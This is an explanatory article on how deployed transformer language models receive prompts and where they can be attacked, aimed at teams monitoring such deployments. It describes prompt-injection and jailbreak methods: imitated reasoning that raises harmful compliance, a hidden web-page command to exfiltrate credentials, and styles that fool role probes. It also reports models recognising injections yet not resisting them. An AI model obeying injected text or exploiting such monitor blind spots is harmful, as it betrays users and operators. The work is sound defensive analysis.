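# The attack surface of deployed transformer language models and what monitoring must cover

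## How a transformer receives a prompt

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Companies now use them in chat windows, search boxes and coding tools, and sometimes let them send email or issue refunds.

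Securing a deployed language model requires knowing its attack surface, meaning all the points where someone can influence the model or extract information from it. The most direct way to find those points, and so determine what a monitoring team must watch, is to follow a single request from the keyboard to the answer.

### A support agent and its 8,000 tokens

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent on a model that it rents from a developer. (The shop is invented, and so are its numbers.) A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. By the time the model starts its reply, it has 8,000 tokens to read. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model processes as a number. The context is the whole token sequence the model reads when it produces its next token. Here is the context for the kettle:

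| Part of the context | Tokens | Share | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 600 | 7.5% | The shop |
| Tool descriptions | 1,400 | 17.5% | The shop |
| User conversation | 1,000 | 12.5% | The customer |
| Web pages and customer uploads | 3,000 | 37.5% | Manufacturers, reviewers, whoever wrote the uploaded file |
| Tool results | 2,000 | 25% | Outside services, such as the courier's tracking system |

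People whom the shop does not employ, and has mostly never heard of, wrote 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens the model reads, or 75%. This is true even if the customer is honest.

### Assembling the context

A deployed model receives the customer's message together with other material. *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists what an agent usually combines with the message: the developer's instruction templates, the conversation so far, internal documents, web content and tool outputs. The input can also include images and speech, because other software first converts them into text or into a form the model can process like text.

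*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles a prompt. Before Codex adds the user's message, it inserts a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions from a configuration file, further instructions collected from several sources, and a note on the current folder and command shell. It sends this list to OpenAI's server, which puts a system message in front, along with the tool definitions and base instructions that Codex supplies. The server controls the content of the system message. No single party therefore writes the whole prompt, and the user may write very little of it. Because the server adds to the prompt, an operator that logs everything its own application sends still doesn't have a record of the model's exact input.

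A formatting rule called a chat template then turns the list into one continuous sequence. It wraps each message in role tags, special markers that label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In the template OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models, one marker opens a message, a short header gives the role, a second marker separates the header from the content, and a third closes the message. The template has five roles, and OpenAI trained the models to resolve conflicting instructions in a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. What most people call the system prompt goes into the developer message, along with the descriptions of the shop's own tools.

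In the shop example, the customer's words get the user tag, and the courier's reply is tagged with the name of the tracking tool. The uploaded file's tag depends on how the file is read. If a tool opens it, its text gets that tool's tag and ranks lowest. If the shop's software pastes it into the customer's message, the same text gets the user tag and ranks equally with the customer's own words. The tag records which slot the software used, which can differ from the text's provenance, the record of who wrote it and how it reached the context.

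Templates also vary from model to model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that each model family writes the same role with entirely different special tokens. Some templates lack a role altogether. Google's Gemma 2 template has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) ran its attack conversations against that model without a system prompt. An operator that switches models may therefore change how much authority its instructions carry without editing them. Even where tags exist, they have limits. A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* puts it, and in the experiments of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), the style of a passage outweighed its tag in the model's internal representation.

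### From text to vectors

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which Roitman (2026) describes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Before training the model, its developer builds the vocabulary from a large body of text. The developer starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary is big enough, typically 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. In Roitman's example, "cryptocurrency" becomes "crypt", "ocur" and "rency".

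A byte-level tokeniser can represent any text because its vocabulary has an entry for every byte. This is convenient for a shop with customers in forty countries, but it also means that a message in a rare language or an odd encoding becomes a valid sequence of numbers without being rejected. Role markers have their own entries in the same vocabulary. In OpenAI's format, for instance, token 200006 opens a message.

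The model next replaces each token's number with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It looks up the vector in an embedding table that has one row per vocabulary entry. According to Roitman, the table for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers each, about 525 million in all. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

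The lookup depends only on the token, so "refund" gets the same row whether the shop wrote it in its instructions or a stranger wrote it on a web page. Because the row doesn't encode word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that encodes each token's position. Many newer models instead rotate some of the vectors by an angle that depends on position, but neither method encodes who wrote the token.

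### How attention mixes the positions

So far each vector describes one token in isolation. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions, so that "it" in the customer's second sentence can pick up something from "kettle" in the first. The formula from Vaswani and colleagues is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. Q is the table of all queries, with one row per position, and K and V are the same for keys and values. A query represents what kind of material is relevant to its position, a key represents what kind of material its position contains, and a value is the content that the position passes on.

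The superscript T means that K is transposed, with its rows turned into columns, so $QK^T$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Each dot product is the score for one pair of positions, and it is high when the query and key point in similar directions. The length of each query or key is d. If the entries of both are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores tend to be larger in magnitude when d is larger. Dividing by √d returns the variance to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, large scores would leave the softmax almost no gradient to learn from.

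Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the weights by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values.

If all 8,000 tokens in the shop's context had the same score, the outsiders' 6,000 would take 75% of the weight. For the 600 tokens of system instructions to take half, each would need a score about 2.5 higher than every other token, since $600 \times e^{2.5}$ is roughly 7,400, the number of other tokens. Training can easily produce gaps of that size, so a text's influence can differ from its share of the tokens. But the instructions' weight is computed from the same kind of scores as everything else's, and the formula has no term for who wrote a token or what authority the writer had.

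A transformer computes attention many times. The original model ran eight sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, in parallel, then passed the result at each position through a small network. Together these steps make a layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The vectors that pass between layers are the model's hidden states, and some monitors read them directly.

### The causal mask and the key-value cache

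Language models add a causal mask to the attention formula, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key comes later in the sequence than the query. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those keys get no weight, and each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. During training, this stops the model from copying the next token instead of predicting it.

The mask affects security in two ways. First, the vectors for the shop's instructions, which stand at the start, cannot change when a hostile web page arrives 3,000 tokens later. This gives only limited protection, because the position that produces the reply comes last and draws on both the instructions and the web page. Second, the hidden states at a given position reflect only the text up to that point, so a monitoring reading taken at the end of the customer's message contains no information about a document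 that the software adds afterwards.

Because earlier positions never change, the serving software can compute their keys and values once and store them in the key-value cache. For each new token, the model computes one new query, key and value and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. With the dimensions Roitman lists for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and two bytes per number, the cache for the shop's 8,000 tokens takes about one gigabyte. Attackers can exploit both this memory use and the time saved by reusing a stored prefix.

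Attention over long contexts takes a lot of computation because doubling the length quadruples the number of scores. A full table has 64 million scores per head at 8,000 tokens and about 16 billion at 128,000. Some models therefore let each token attend only to its nearest neighbours, 4,096 of them in one Mistral model. In such a layer, the last of the shop's 8,000 positions cannot attend directly to the system instructions, whose content must reach it through intermediate positions, layer by layer. For this reason, other designs keep full attention in every few layers.

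### One token at a time

After the last layer, the model turns the final position's hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software selects a token, often by a weighted random draw, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The software stops when the model emits a special token that marks the end of the answer. Hugging Face observes that all models of this kind, chat-trained or not, work by continuing a sequence of tokens.

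Because the model draws each token at random, the same context can lead to different replies. A prompt that fails on an attacker's first try may succeed on the tenth, so a tester who tries it once learns little. Many applications also show the reply as the model generates it, so a monitor that checks only finished replies acts after the customer has read most of the text.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. The gpt-oss format puts this text in a separate channel. OpenAI warns developers not to show it to users, because the company did not train it to the same safety standard as the answers. After the final answer, the software should drop the reasoning from the context of the next turn, so a monitoring team that wants to examine the reasoning has to capture it as the model produces it.

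### The agent loop

The steps so far describe a chatbot. An agent is a model run in a loop that can call tools and act on their results. A tool call is structured output that specifies an action for the surrounding software to take, such as running a command or sending a message. The model only emits tokens, and the software carries out the action with whatever permissions the operator gave it.

In the Codex cycle Bolin describes, the model either writes a message for the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, Codex runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. When the user replies, Codex sends the model the new message along with the whole history, including earlier tool calls.

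In the broken kettle case, the model might first request the delivery record. The courier's system returns a status code and a free-text note, and the shop's software appends both to the context. The driver who typed the note has therefore written into the context of an agent that can issue refunds. If the next tool result also runs to 2,000 tokens, the context grows to 10,000 tokens and the outsiders' share rises from 75% to 80%, because the shop's own text stays at 2,000 tokens.

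Text that enters this way tends to stay in the context. The cache covers only the opening part of a new request that exactly matches the start of an earlier one, so Codex avoids editing old messages. When permissions change mid-conversation, it appends a message with the new permissions and leaves the old one in place. This improves speed, but a hostile sentence from the third tool result is still in the context when the thirtieth arrives.

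It remains at least until the context window runs out. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both input and output. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the list of messages with a shorter one. In the current version, the shorter list includes an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a monitor on the operator's side that has read every message before compaction may still be unable to tell what was kept.

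### Names for the attacks, the deployments and the defence

Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections are both written by the user, but they break different rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should refuse, as when a customer talks a shop's support agent into explaining how to make a weapon. Direct prompt injection is an attempt to override the operator's instructions through the user's own message. For example, the shop might reserve refunds above a certain sum for human staff, and a customer might try to talk the agent into issuing one anyway. The model's general safeguards have no reason to block this, because a refund isn't dangerous in itself. One message can attempt both attacks. In an early public case of direct injection in 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions.

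In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The customer is often the victim. For example, a page about kettles could contain text that gets the agent to send the customer's address to a stranger, and the customer would see only an ordinary reply. Such a page is untrusted text, meaning text in the context written by someone with no authority to instruct the model.

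*Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* states that any component that can supply tokens is a possible place for injection, and that the model receives those tokens with no built-in distinction between trusted and untrusted. The first claim is a sound rule for listing injection points. The second is slightly overstated, because role tags do mark a distinction and developers train models to respect it, although the architecture does not enforce it.

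Prompts are only part of the attack surface. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks through the prompt from attacks through the training data, which happen before the model is deployed. It also distinguishes attackers who can only send inputs and observe outputs from attackers who have the model's weights and can use them to design better attacks. The shop did not train its model and cannot inspect the training data, but it can monitor the prompts.

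How much there is to monitor depends on where the model is deployed. External deployment is the use of a model by people or organisations outside its developer, through an application, a programming interface or released weights, as in the shop example. Internal deployment is the use of a model within its developer's own work, including research, coding, evaluation and training. The transformer works identically in both, but the shop's agent reads product pages and issues refunds through tool calls, while an internal agent may read source code and experiment logs and use tool calls to start training runs.

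A monitor is a system that examines a model's traffic, internal state or actions and can block them, raise an alarm or send them for review. Each step between the user's typing and the model's answer is a possible observation point, a place in the deployment where a monitor can read data. Few parties have access to every observation point. The shop can read the customer's message, the pages its software fetches, the tool calls and the reply. The company that runs the model can also read the exact token sequence and the hidden states, but it may not know that a passage under the user tag came from an uploaded file. Codex receives the model's reasoning from OpenAI's server as a short summary and an encrypted block.

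## Why the model cannot be relied on to tell instructions from data

A hostile web page would pose little risk to the shop if the shop's model always identified who wrote each passage correctly and never followed instructions from strangers. Developers train their models to do this, with some success. But the model has to infer who wrote each passage from the same stream of tokens that the attacker writes in. That leaves open how often it gets this wrong and whether better training could eliminate these errors.

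### The comparison with databases

Web engineers have already solved a problem that looks much the same. A website that searches for customers by name sends its database a query in a language called SQL. If the site pastes a visitor's text directly into the query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. This attack, SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old. Engineers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the query with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately as the slot's value. The database never interprets that value as a command, whatever it contains.

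In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warned security teams not to expect the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. A database processes commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no slot that holds text without interpreting it. A role tag doesn't create such a slot, because the tag and the text it labels go through the same computation.

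David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has none. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable" one. He expects that designers can make attacks less likely and limit their impact but may never rule them out.

### The inseparability theorem

Three independent researchers, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), have tried to turn this intuition into a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They divide the context into trusted instructions, which the application's developer writes, and untrusted content. Their security property, Semantic-Faithful Control, requires that two untrusted inputs with the same meaning always lead to the same control decisions by the model, such as whether to refuse a request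 or call a tool. For example, a customer's refund request should get the same answer whether it is written in plain English or in a strange character encoding.

The proof starts from the weighted sum that attention computes. Pant and colleagues group its terms by author:

$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

Here c is a position where the model forms its decision, $h_j$ is the hidden state at position j, $W_V$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into values, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the attention weight. T is the set of trusted positions and U the set of untrusted ones. The agent can read the customer's message only if the untrusted positions get some weight, and any weight lets a stranger's text enter the calculation behind the decision.

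An invented model with a single attention head shows what this can do. Suppose each value is one number, and a positive total means "leave this refund to human staff" while a negative total means "issue it". The trusted positions have a combined weight of 0.7 and a value of +1. The untrusted positions have a weight of 0.3 and a value of −3. The total is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-3) = -0.2$$

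and the agent issues the refund, although the shop's instructions had more than twice the weight. With an untrusted value of −2 the total would have been +0.1, and the instructions would have held. The sign flips once the value drops below about −2.33. So the split shows that a stranger's text can contribute to the decision, while the numbers the model learned in training determine whether it contributes enough to change it. A real model also combines many heads over dozens of layers, and later layers can undo what an earlier one did.

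A model could in principle protect itself by recognising which contributions come from strangers and discounting them. The second part of the proof is about how well it can do that. Suppose a classifier receives one internal vector, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to guess which. Its lowest possible error rate is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each possible vector's probability under trusted text and its probability under untrusted text. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

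In a toy case with only two possible readings, high and low, trusted text gives a high reading 90% of the time and untrusted text 30% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.6 for each reading, so TV is 0.6 and the formula gives an error of 20%. The best classifier treats high readings as trusted and low ones as untrusted, so it misjudges 10% of trusted passages and 30% of untrusted ones, which averages to the same 20%.

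Even at a TV of 0.98, the best possible classifier has an error of 1%. If the shop's agent read 10,000 passages a day, half of them from each side, that classifier would misjudge about 100. Those figures describe ordinary text, but attackers choose their text. Pant and colleagues give a second version of the formula for an attacker who picks passages that resemble trusted ones. In the toy case, an attacker who sends only passages with a high reading lowers TV to 0.1 and raises the error to 45%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

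The last part of the proof is that developers can train on only finitely many of the endless ways to word or encode a request, and correct behaviour on those examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. Pant and colleagues conclude that as long as trusted and untrusted text share one pipeline, no mechanism inside it can guarantee perfect Semantic-Faithful Control. They present this as a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models built this way.

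### How much the proof establishes

The formula is standard statistics, and it rules out perfect recovery of provenance only if the two distributions overlap. The distributions of initial embeddings must overlap, because "refund" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues also found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the tokeniser, also appeared in a collection of user messages. But a transformer can also use its later hidden states. After the first layer, the hidden state for "refund" can contain information about the role tag that came before it. Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions of these later states overlap.

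They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared hidden states from 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts using maximum mean discrepancy, which rose from 0.61 at the first layer they measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 near the output. They interpreted these values as substantial overlap. The discrepancy can't show overlap, because two sets of points can lie very close together without touching, which gives a small discrepancy and a total variation distance (TV) of 1. The two sets of texts also differed in subject and style, so the measurement doesn't isolate the effect of provenance.

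Pant and colleagues also make a slip near the end of the proof. They show that training cannot guarantee the right decision for a wording the model has never seen, and then write as though that decision must be wrong. A child who has practised a few hundred sums has no guarantee of getting the next one right, but may well do so. This objection doesn't affect the conclusion that there is no guarantee, but it does mean that the proof fails to show that every such model must fail on some input.

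In one behavioural test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 refused all five attacks, and only the length and phrasing of their replies changed. Zou and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of real failures. They found strings of meaningless text that made several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

Semantic-Faithful Control is also an odd proxy for security. An agent would satisfy it if it obeyed every instruction on every web page, regardless of how it was encoded, or if it never issued a refund to anyone.

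A shop that already loses some money to dishonest returns does not need to meet the standard of "perfect". *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) contains a related theorem that an attacker can fool any learned separator of commands and data "with non-zero probability". A softmax gives every token some probability, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, a model can produce any tool call with non-zero probability, even when nobody is attacking it. A shop needs to know whether the failure rate is one in ten or one in a billion, and neither theorem helps estimate it.

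Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from their result. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that meet only through a restricted interface. Another uses typed attention, which blocks attention from untrusted positions into the trusted part of the computation. A third leaves permission for tool calls to a policy engine outside the model. The theorem gives a security team reason to reject any vendor's promise of complete protection by training alone. Measuring how well models separate instructions from data in practice takes experiments.

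### What role probes measure

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell) introduces role probes, small classifiers that read the hidden state at one token and estimate how strongly the model represents that token as system text, user text, reasoning, the assistant's answer or tool output.

In ordinary chats, the tag and the writing style always agree, so a probe trained on them could learn the style and ignore the tag. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of plain web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each passage, each wrapped in a different role's tags. They trained the probe on the hidden states of the passage and left out those of the tags. Since the five copies had the same words, the probe could learn only how each tag affects the hidden states of the text inside it.

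They then ran the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. With all tags removed, it scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Although the probe had learned only to identify tags, it was responding to the style of the text.

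One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the test on 200 real conversations and four models. This time they put users' messages under tool tags, where text from a web page imitating a customer would appear to the shop's agent. The messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never more than 20% as tool output.

For system text, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at token 100 scored about 5%. Codex, for example, is an agent that appends new permissions in the middle of a conversation. If other models behave the same way, they may give a late instruction from the operator less weight than its tag calls for.

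### From role confusion to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues use the term role confusion for a model treating text that resembles a trusted role as if it had that role's authority. A probe score alone doesn't show that the model acts on this confusion, so they used attacks to test whether it does.

In the first test, the attacker adds a passage to the user's message that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is permissible. The test used 313 harmful requests on six models. The models had complied with at most 4% of such requests without the imitation, but the attack raised average success to about 61%. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, which suggests that the models accepted the passage without weighing the argument.

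The researchers then had another model rewrite each imitation in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but dropping the characteristic style. The success rate fell to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the passage's average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. Because the argument stayed the same, this is good evidence that style made the difference, though a rewrite changes many features of a text at once.

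The second test is closer to the shop's situation. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates over 1,000 attempts. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. In the lowest-scoring group 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 70% in the highest. The score, which is available before the model writes any of its reply, predicted success even after they controlled for the role each template gave as its source.

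The results of Ye and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representation. The probe reads tags accurately when the text is neutral, so the hidden states do contain a record of the tag. In the experiments, style pushes the hidden state in the same direction as a tag does, usually more strongly. A classifier trained on cases where tag and style conflict might still recover the tag. In the error formula, TV may be large for neutral text, but the attacker's choice of style defeats this particular probe.

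A model may follow an injected instruction because it misjudges who is speaking, but sometimes it judges correctly and acts badly anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on the small model Qwen3-8B. It covered 634 turns in which the model had received an injection and a probe had detected a sign of it in the hidden states. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action, so better perception of who was speaking would not have helped.

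### Which models these results cover

The imitation test covered six models that OpenAI released in 2025: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. Attacks succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time against the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time against the other three. Against three models from other developers, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, they succeeded between 74% and 92% of the time. The probes need access to hidden states, so they were run only on open-weight models: the two gpt-oss models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

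Developers have released several generations of models since then, and Ye and colleagues expected safety training to teach newer models to recognise their attack, so their success rates are not a reliable guide to models from late 2026. Whether the underlying confusion persists is a separate question, and tests on newer models provide some evidence.

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey adapted role probes to two open-weight models of that year, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They measured how much the injected text resembled system text and compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma for unsuccessful ones.

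Role confusion is therefore linked to attack success in these models too, though the gap on Gemma is small. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or attack type could explain part of the link. They work for Operant AI, a security vendor, and describe their version of the probe as exploratory. They did not test whether style still outweighs tags, and both models are small.

### Training models to respect an order of priority

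The main response from developers has been to train the order of priority into the model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this instruction hierarchy in 2024, at first without the developer level. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, state the rule precisely. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $C_i$ the set of replies that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the highest role. Then

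$$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i \quad \text{if that set is not empty, and} \quad B_i = B_{i-1} \text{ otherwise}$$

Each role can narrow the set of replies that the roles above it allow, but cannot rule them all out. Suppose a shop forbids its agent to promise refunds above £100. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the agent gives one, because it can reply in French and stay within the limit. If a customer insists on a promise of £200, no reply can satisfy both the customer and the shop, so the agent ignores the demand.

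Read literally, the rule also lets a web page add any instruction that no higher-priority instruction forbids. If a page told a shop's agent to recommend a certain brand of kettle, an agent following the rule would do so unless the shop had forbidden it. The rule also depends on the model knowing which role each passage belongs to, so role confusion undermines it.

Still, training a model to put higher-priority instructions first works better than the theory might suggest. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a short program confirmed that it had kept to the higher-priority instruction. A second model wrote the conflicting instructions and revised them whenever they failed. Averaged over 16 tests, GPT-5-Mini kept to the higher-priority instruction in 84.1% of cases before the training and 94.1% after. Its resistance to OpenAI's internal set of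 fixed prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%, but on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, and their average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. These tasks came from the same families as the training tasks, so the result may overstate how well the method works. Training also reduced how often the model's chat answers beat those of OpenAI's older model o1, from 71% to 66%. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the trained model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, as tends to happen in adaptive tests of defences.

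Other work shows that models rely heavily on such training to follow the order of priority. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which accuracy dropped sharply when instructions from different roles conflicted. Stating the order in the prompt barely helped. In one set of tests, models responded more to social signs of authority than to the order they were supposed to follow.

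Four levels may also be too few for an agent that takes text from a dozen sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in coding tests, every model became less accurate as the number of privilege levels rose from 6 to 8 to 12. The tests with more levels also contained more conflicts, which may explain part of the drop.

Researchers have tried several other training methods. StruQ marks the boundary between the prompt and the data with reserved separators, and trains the model to follow only instructions in the prompt. SecAlign uses pairs of replies to an injected prompt, and trains the model to prefer the reply that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection. Meta SecAlign is a later, open-weight version. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes an easy way to produce such pairs. The method takes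 two conflicting text-processing instructions that ordinary programs can carry out, and runs both programs to produce the two replies.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt-injection techniques, classes StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign as mitigations rather than fixes, and cites attacks produced by reinforcement learning that defeat defences of this type. An operator should still prefer a model with this training. A drop in attack success from 36% to 12% against determined people is worth having, provided the operator plans for the remaining 12%.

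### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Training leaves the architecture unchanged, so the model still uses one embedding table for text from every source. Some researchers have changed the architecture itself. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned vector for the token's role to each token's embedding, much as the original transformer adds a vector for position. The word "refund" then enters the first layer as a different vector in the shop's instructions than on a web page. ASIDE goes further and transforms the embeddings so that instruction and data tokens are distinct from the start.

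Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs that escape their theorem, although it may not meet their own criteria. They require a provenance label that survives every layer and that attention cannot alter, and a distinct embedding at the input does not ensure either. They also point out that identifying a text's source does not stop the text from influencing the decision, since the position that produces the reply still draws on all of it. Separate embeddings should make provenance much easier for the model to recover, but training still has to teach the model how to use it.

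Typed attention could block the influence altogether, but an agent that cannot consult the courier's record when deciding on a refund isn't much use. The shop rents its model, so it cannot make either change itself and can only choose a developer that has.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and notes that hostile data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call when the agent follows no outside instruction. If the courier's record falsely states that six kettles arrived broken, the agent may refund six while correctly following the shop's rules.

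Finally, all of these designs need something outside the model to decide which tokens count as data. An upload pasted into the customer's message gets the customer's role vector, and the model preserves that wrong label.

### Recording provenance outside the model

The software around the model can track where each piece of text came from much more reliably than the model can. It has the address of the web page it fetched, and it can identify the reply to its call to the courier's system. It loses this information only when it joins everything into one sequence without keeping a record of the pieces. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* likewise concludes from its theorem that firm guarantees require provenance to be kept outside the model in a form that cannot be forged.

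For the shop, such a record could look like this:

| Passage | Role tag in the context | Provenance in the shop's record | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's typed message | User | This customer, through the chat window | May make requests within the shop's rules |
| Uploaded file, pasted into the message | User | Unknown author, uploaded by this customer | None |
| Free-text note on the delivery | Tool | A driver, through the courier's system | None |
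| Model's summary of earlier turns | Assistant | The model, after reading all of the above | No more than its least trusted source |

The tags and the record differ in the second row. Several vendors' policies, as Damianakis and Psounis summarise them, give uploaded files and text quoted inside a user's message no authority, just like web pages. The user tag covers the whole message, so it cannot mark these passages separately. The record can, if the software also notes where each passage begins and ends in the token sequence. The last row matters for agents that compress long conversations, because a summary could otherwise present a stranger's sentence as the model's own words, with no sign of where it came from.

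A record of this kind allows rules that do not depend on the model's judgement. David C recommends one that came out of an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would end automatic refunds at the shop, because the agent always reads the courier's note first and the driver has no right to issue refunds. The shop would need software outside the model to enforce the rule, either by keeping the note away from any step that can pay out money or by requiring a person to approve the payment.

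David C advises operators to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and to respond to failed calls, since attackers usually need several tries. The 52 attempts per task in OpenAI's test support this. Watching for failed calls won't catch every attacker, because one who plants text on a web page can practise on a private copy of a similar agent, and the operator then sees only the finished attack.

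The record also cannot show which passage influenced the model. After a suspicious refund, investigators can use it to list every outside party whose text was in the context when the agent issued the refund.

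## Listing the inputs of an external deployment

A provenance record can label text only from sources the team has identified. Before deployment, the team therefore makes an input inventory, which lists every channel through which text can reach the model, and updates it whenever someone adds a tool, a data source or a feature. The shop's engineers would quickly name the chat window and the courier's tracking system, but they might take longer to think of the writing inside a customer's photo or a note the agent previously saved about a customer.

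### How to make the inventory

The team should start from what the model receives, because system diagrams tend to show what the designers intended. It runs test conversations that use every feature, captures the whole context of each and traces every passage to a source. A passage that nobody can trace suggests that the list is missing a channel. The provider of a rented model may also add text on its own server, as OpenAI does for Codex, and the operator can learn of that channel only from the provider's documentation.

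The team then identifies who can write to each source. The shop owns its product database, but if manufacturers submit the descriptions, they can put text into the agent's input. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by this kind of access. Some can only send prompts, while others control web pages or emails that a model may read later, supply training data, or tamper with the files that describe a tool. An attacker can also move between these positions, for instance by starting as an ordinary user and then planting text on a public page for the agent to retrieve.

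For each channel, the team records:

- who can write to it, including people who write through someone else's system
- whether the operator's software sees the text before the model does
- what authority the text should carry, whatever its role tag
- how long the text persists
- which tools the model can call while the text is in its context

The shop's software can't screen every input. OpenAI's API offers its own web search and can connect a model to outside tool servers. Results from both go straight from OpenAI's server into the model's context, without passing through the shop's software.

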